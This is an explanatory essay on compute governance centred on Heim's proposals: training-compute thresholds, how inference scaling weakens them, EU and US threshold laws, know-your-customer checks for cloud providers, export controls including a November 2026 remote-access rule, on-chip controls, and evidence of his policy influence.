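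Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Aya 23 8B, for instance, easily beat BLOOM with only 4.5% as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This evidence is weaker than it seems because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. The examples do show that better data and methods matter, which Heim and Koessler accept. In a revised version of their paper, they replied that Hooker had raised relevant challenges but had misjudged what thresholds were for and how existing rules used them.

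Despite their disagreement, both sides want regulators to combine compute with other measures. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would rank models by an index of several measures. Heim and Koessler also consider a moving threshold, tied to the model trained with the most compute. Either approach would keep the number of regulated developers manageable, but models with the same dangerous capability could drop out of scope as the frontier advanced, which is also the problem the access effect creates.

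Other writers disagreed about how much regulation should rely on compute thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended them as a filter, arguing that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepted thresholds as a way to get the largest developers talking to the government, but expected them to fail as a basis for costlier rules.

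### When models think for longer

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that later training usually added about 1% to the total and was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Soon afterwards, in September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that improved when it spent more compute reasoning about each question.

Ord uses the rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4). Its training compute would be far below the European and American thresholds, but it would perform as well as models above both.

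Such a large gain is not always available, because many methods eventually stop improving with more inference. The gains are greatest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The user also pays for the extra compute on every question. But a malicious user might need only a few answers, and Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 had already used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

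Heim and Koessler had suggested lowering thresholds by about a factor of ten to allow for improvements after pre-training. Ord's example would require a factor of more than 600, which would move a threshold of 10^26 to about 1.6 × 10^23 and cover many more developers. Heim and Koessler's two-stage design does not solve the problem, because a model below the threshold is never tested for its capabilities. Ord suggests a separate, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though he admits this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

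Developers can also use inference compute during training, by having a model reason at length and then training a new model on the results. If they use the output as pre-training data, training runs may start growing again and thresholds may regain some of their value. It would then matter a great deal whether regulators count the compute used to generate the data. Heim and Koessler's method would leave it out, whereas a recital of the EU's AI Act includes it, which has held up better as training methods have changed.

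Researchers disagree about how inference scaling will affect the risks from models that anyone can download. Ord expects these models to become less dangerous, since users must pay for the inference themselves. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that malicious users may turn to these models because extra inference narrows the gap with the best private ones. Both could be right if the cost deters mass use but not a single well-funded attack. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds remain useful for preliminary screening but governments also need rules for inference. This resembles Heim and Koessler's idea of a first filter, but with less confidence in what the filter will catch.

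### Thresholds in law at the end of 2026

The best-known thresholds predate Heim and Koessler's paper, so it cannot be their source. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and the EU's figure of 10^25 dates from the same year. Heim's 2022 proposal for compute tiers at public facilities does not show that he helped set either number.

The American order required developers to notify the government of large training runs, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. Heim and Koessler approved because these duties mostly gave officials information. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

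Under the AI Act, the EU still presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose such a risk, an exception that fits Heim and Koessler's design. The Commission published guidelines in July 2025, partly to answer companies' complaints about the burden, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The duties began to apply that August, with enforcement due a year later.

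Updating the EU threshold has proved difficult. In mid-2024, developers had officially reported only one model available in the EU above it, though outside estimates added several more. France and Germany later pushed to raise the threshold to help their own companies (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change it without new legislation, but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, when tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Heim and Koessler had recommended reviewing the American threshold at least every couple of months.

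In the United States, compute thresholds moved into state law. California's frontier AI law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a second tier for large developers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The federal government may challenge these laws, because President Trump ordered agencies in December 2025 to contest state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported.

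New York's legislature originally combined the compute threshold with a $100 million training-cost test. Lawmakers replaced the cost test with a $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Revenue is a more durable way to spare small developers, because it still protects them when 10^26 operations become cheap. But a small company could then build a dangerous model without facing the duties reserved for large ones.

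## Checks on cloud customers, export controls and controls built into chips

A training-compute threshold has no effect unless someone notices when a developer crosses it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed giving that job to cloud companies, which already track how many hours each customer uses each chip because they bill by the hour. But American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities.

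### Identity checks on the largest customers

The proposal adapts banks' know-your-customer (KYC) rules. It would cover only customers whose total use approached a high threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a customer running H100s at 40% utilization would reach the threshold after about 14 million chip-hours. Providers would set warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since orders this large cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team.

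To identify the customer, the provider would then collect the company's registration documents, the names of its directors and the identity details of its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It would check these against government registries, ask what the compute was for and look into any plan to sublet it. Afterwards it would watch for signs of use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as training by a customer that had said it would only run a finished model.

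The provider would keep most of this information and report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Customers could be reported for reasons such as being on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unexplained funding, or requesting far more compute than the leading models had used. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, regularly review the threshold, investigate providers and penalize those that deliberately broke the rules. It could also order a provider to suspend a customer.

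Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. US regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules for more than a decade after 1972, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers then began splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could divide its work among several cloud companies in the same way. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to catch this, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share.

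### What a provider can learn without reading customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from identity checks to four roles for cloud providers, some of which they already partly perform.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and hardware from theft and attack | Good enough against opportunists, but not against expert state-backed hackers |
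| Record keeper | Keeps information on customers and their compute use | High, since providers already keep much of it |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether their use matches what they declared | Likely for identity, type of work and amount of compute, but not for details such as training data |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | High for a whole account, but not for a single model |

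Chip-hours give only an upper limit on training compute. They do not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones or served a finished model to the public.

Network traffic helps to distinguish a large training run from a model that serves the public. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with each other in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside world. A model that serves the public has to exchange data with its users. In interviews with Heim and colleagues, six commercial providers said that they often collected such information already, to improve their services. Providers can collect it without access to the customer's code or data, but they cannot tell from it what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a required safety test.

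Software can sort jobs using such data, but even the 5% error rate it has achieved in research may be too high for reports to a regulator. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were reportable training runs and the software were right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag nine or ten of the reportable ones and about 50 of the others. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the software's results with what customers have declared, and investigating doubtful cases before reporting them.

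Customers may also disguise their work, though this would probably reduce performance. Heim and colleagues recommend also tracking the rate of computing to catch customers who split a training run among providers, since each stage would still need an unusually large number of chips at once.

The scheme is weakest where the provider and the developer have the same interests. Google trains models in its own data centers, Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues acknowledge an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports in such cases, and they suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and possibly licenses for providers. Much of frontier AI development falls into this category, so cloud oversight would be most independent for developers without such ties.

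### Privacy and the risk that customers leave

The main privacy concern is that governments could use the scheme to obtain commercial secrets or watch people they have no reason to investigate. Heim and colleagues respond that it would cover a few companies, whose data generally has less legal protection than individuals' data. Foreign customers may still distrust it. In 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft, under its foreign intelligence powers, to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the customer's own government, which would pass on only agreed information.

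Because cloud computing works remotely, customers can also avoid American checks by renting from a provider elsewhere, and the riskiest customers have the most reason to do so. Both papers therefore call for common international standards, modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Heim and colleagues also consider making access to advanced chips conditional on adopting the checks. That would work only while the United States and its partners controlled the supply of those chips, and it could damage the American chip industry.

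### The draft rule of January 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also took up part of this agenda. It directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any whose training runs exceeded 10^26 operations. Owners of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, although about 32,000 could complete a reportable training run in 90 days.

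The department published a draft rule in January 2024. It was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme in that providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify every foreign customer, however small. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticized such checks as ineffective against cyberattacks, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers. The draft was narrower in that it left out American customers, and it gave the government no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later.

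The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to report large training runs. An order Trump had signed in 2021 still authorized identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but its purpose was to combat malicious cyber activity.

### Renting chips that cannot be shipped

KYC checks also matter for export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to ship advanced AI chips to China. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could therefore legally rent one in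 another country. Heim and Egan described this gap to the department in a 2023 public comment.

A bill introduced in Congress that July would have banned American support for using controlled chips remotely from China. Egan and Heim objected that a ban would take business from American cloud companies and encourage China to develop its own supply. They also saw an advantage in renting chips rather than exporting them, because a provider can measure a customer's computing and cut it off at any time, whereas an exporter cannot retrieve a chip or control its use once it has shipped. They recommended requiring a license only when a customer above the threshold was on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of restricted foreign organizations.

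Smuggling undermines the controls more directly, and its scale is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In 2026 US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but the value of any chips that reached China may be much smaller.

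### The AI Diffusion Framework and the dispute over export controls

The Biden administration tried to address both smuggling and remote access with a worldwide system of licenses. BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, days before Biden left office. Companies could export AI chips to 18 allies and partners with few restrictions, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained largely cut off. Most other countries faced limits on the total computing power they could import, with exceptions for small orders and approved data center operators. The framework also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

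Heim, by then at RAND, analyzed the framework that month and saw it as an attempt to use American dominance in chips to build a worldwide AI industry on American security terms. Its success would depend partly on whether countries facing limits could buy chips elsewhere, and he thought Chinese chipmakers could not yet supply them in large numbers. Industry and several US partners objected strongly to the limits. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

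Critics also argued that export controls did not work. Their best evidence came in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier. Heim replied that DeepSeek could use chips sold legally to China before the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, so the controls would take longer to have an effect. In a RAND commentary that May, he accepted that Chinese models were catching up but said the American advantage lay in total compute. A country with more chips can run more copies of its models, serve more users and carry out more experiments, even if its best model is only slightly better.

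This reply is plausible, since running AI systems at scale takes many chips, but it is a large concession to the critics. If Chinese developers can match American models, export controls do not keep dangerous capabilities from them, and the controls' main benefit is economic and military advantage. The reply also leaves open whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry, a drawback Heim had recognized in the case of cloud services.

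The United States has since both loosened and tightened its controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain AI chips to China. Ten months later the administration restricted remote access.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains its scope. A company now needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips within a foreign country if it knows that both of these conditions apply:

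- the chips will go into a data center that provides computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China;
- the computing power provided to such companies exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

Johnson describes the restriction as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's more detailed account, it depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a data center in Malaysia that serves the local subsidiary of a Chinese company can fall under the rule.

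TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit corresponds to about 750 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips would take about two years to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the level at which Egan and Heim's checks might have begun. The rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than those checks might have.

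Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading customers over several sites, because linked data centers count as one. The rule also applies if a data center begins serving Chinese companies after receiving the chips. Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

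To curb smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The department may penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including its control on model weights.

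Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. The rule controls the supply of chips to the data center, which gives operators a strong reason to investigate who owns their customers. The rule resembles a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme in that respect, but its stated target is data centers in third countries. It does not replace the reports on large training runs that the 2024 draft would have required from American cloud companies.

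### Controls inside the chip

Licenses and customer checks depend on what companies know and report. A hardware-enabled mechanism would instead put some of the control in the chip or its firmware. In a 2024 RAND paper, Kulp, Heim and colleagues examined two designs that might make it safe to export chips that would otherwise be restricted. In one, the chip needs a renewable digital license and no longer works at full capacity once the license runs out. In the other, the chip can connect at high speed only to a fixed group of chips, so a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into a cluster large enough for frontier training.

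Some hardware features could verify facts without restricting use. The H100 and several other processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that keeps code and data confidential. A developer might use it to prove to a regulator that it had run a certain safety test, while revealing nothing else about the model. The regulator could not learn this from chip-hours or network traffic. However, Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

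Heim also published a warning that year about the limits of such mechanisms. New features don't affect chips already sold, so they take years to cover much of the world's supply. A government that owns the chips can also take its time studying them for ways to disable the controls.

Congress has focused on a simpler feature, location verification. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to be able to verify their location, and exporters would have to report signs of diversion. Location checks could reveal that a chip had left its approved country, but not who was renting it or for what purpose. Any version not enacted by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. The main provisions of the November 2026 rule rely on licenses, customer checks and reports.

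### Evidence of influence on policy

GovAI's statement that Heim's work shaped American and British policy is hard to confirm. He took part in consultations through submissions on public computing in both countries and the comment to the Commerce Department on cloud access. But the British review made no practical recommendation on the risks of compute-intensive AI, despite his submission.

The American cloud rules resemble Heim's proposals more closely, but they had other origins. In 2021 Trump had already ordered the Commerce Department to require identity checks, and Egan and Heim acknowledged that Microsoft had proposed know-your-customer checks for advanced AI before they did. Their paper came out in the same month as Biden's order, too late to have been the source of its cloud provisions. Heim had co-signed a call for such checks earlier in 2023, so he may have helped popularize the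 idea, but similar wording doesn't show that officials took it from him.

The November 2026 rule is even weaker evidence. It closes the gap that Egan and Heim described, and it uses a compute threshold and ownership checks, as they suggested. But it applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to restrict only those on the Entity List. BIS (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.
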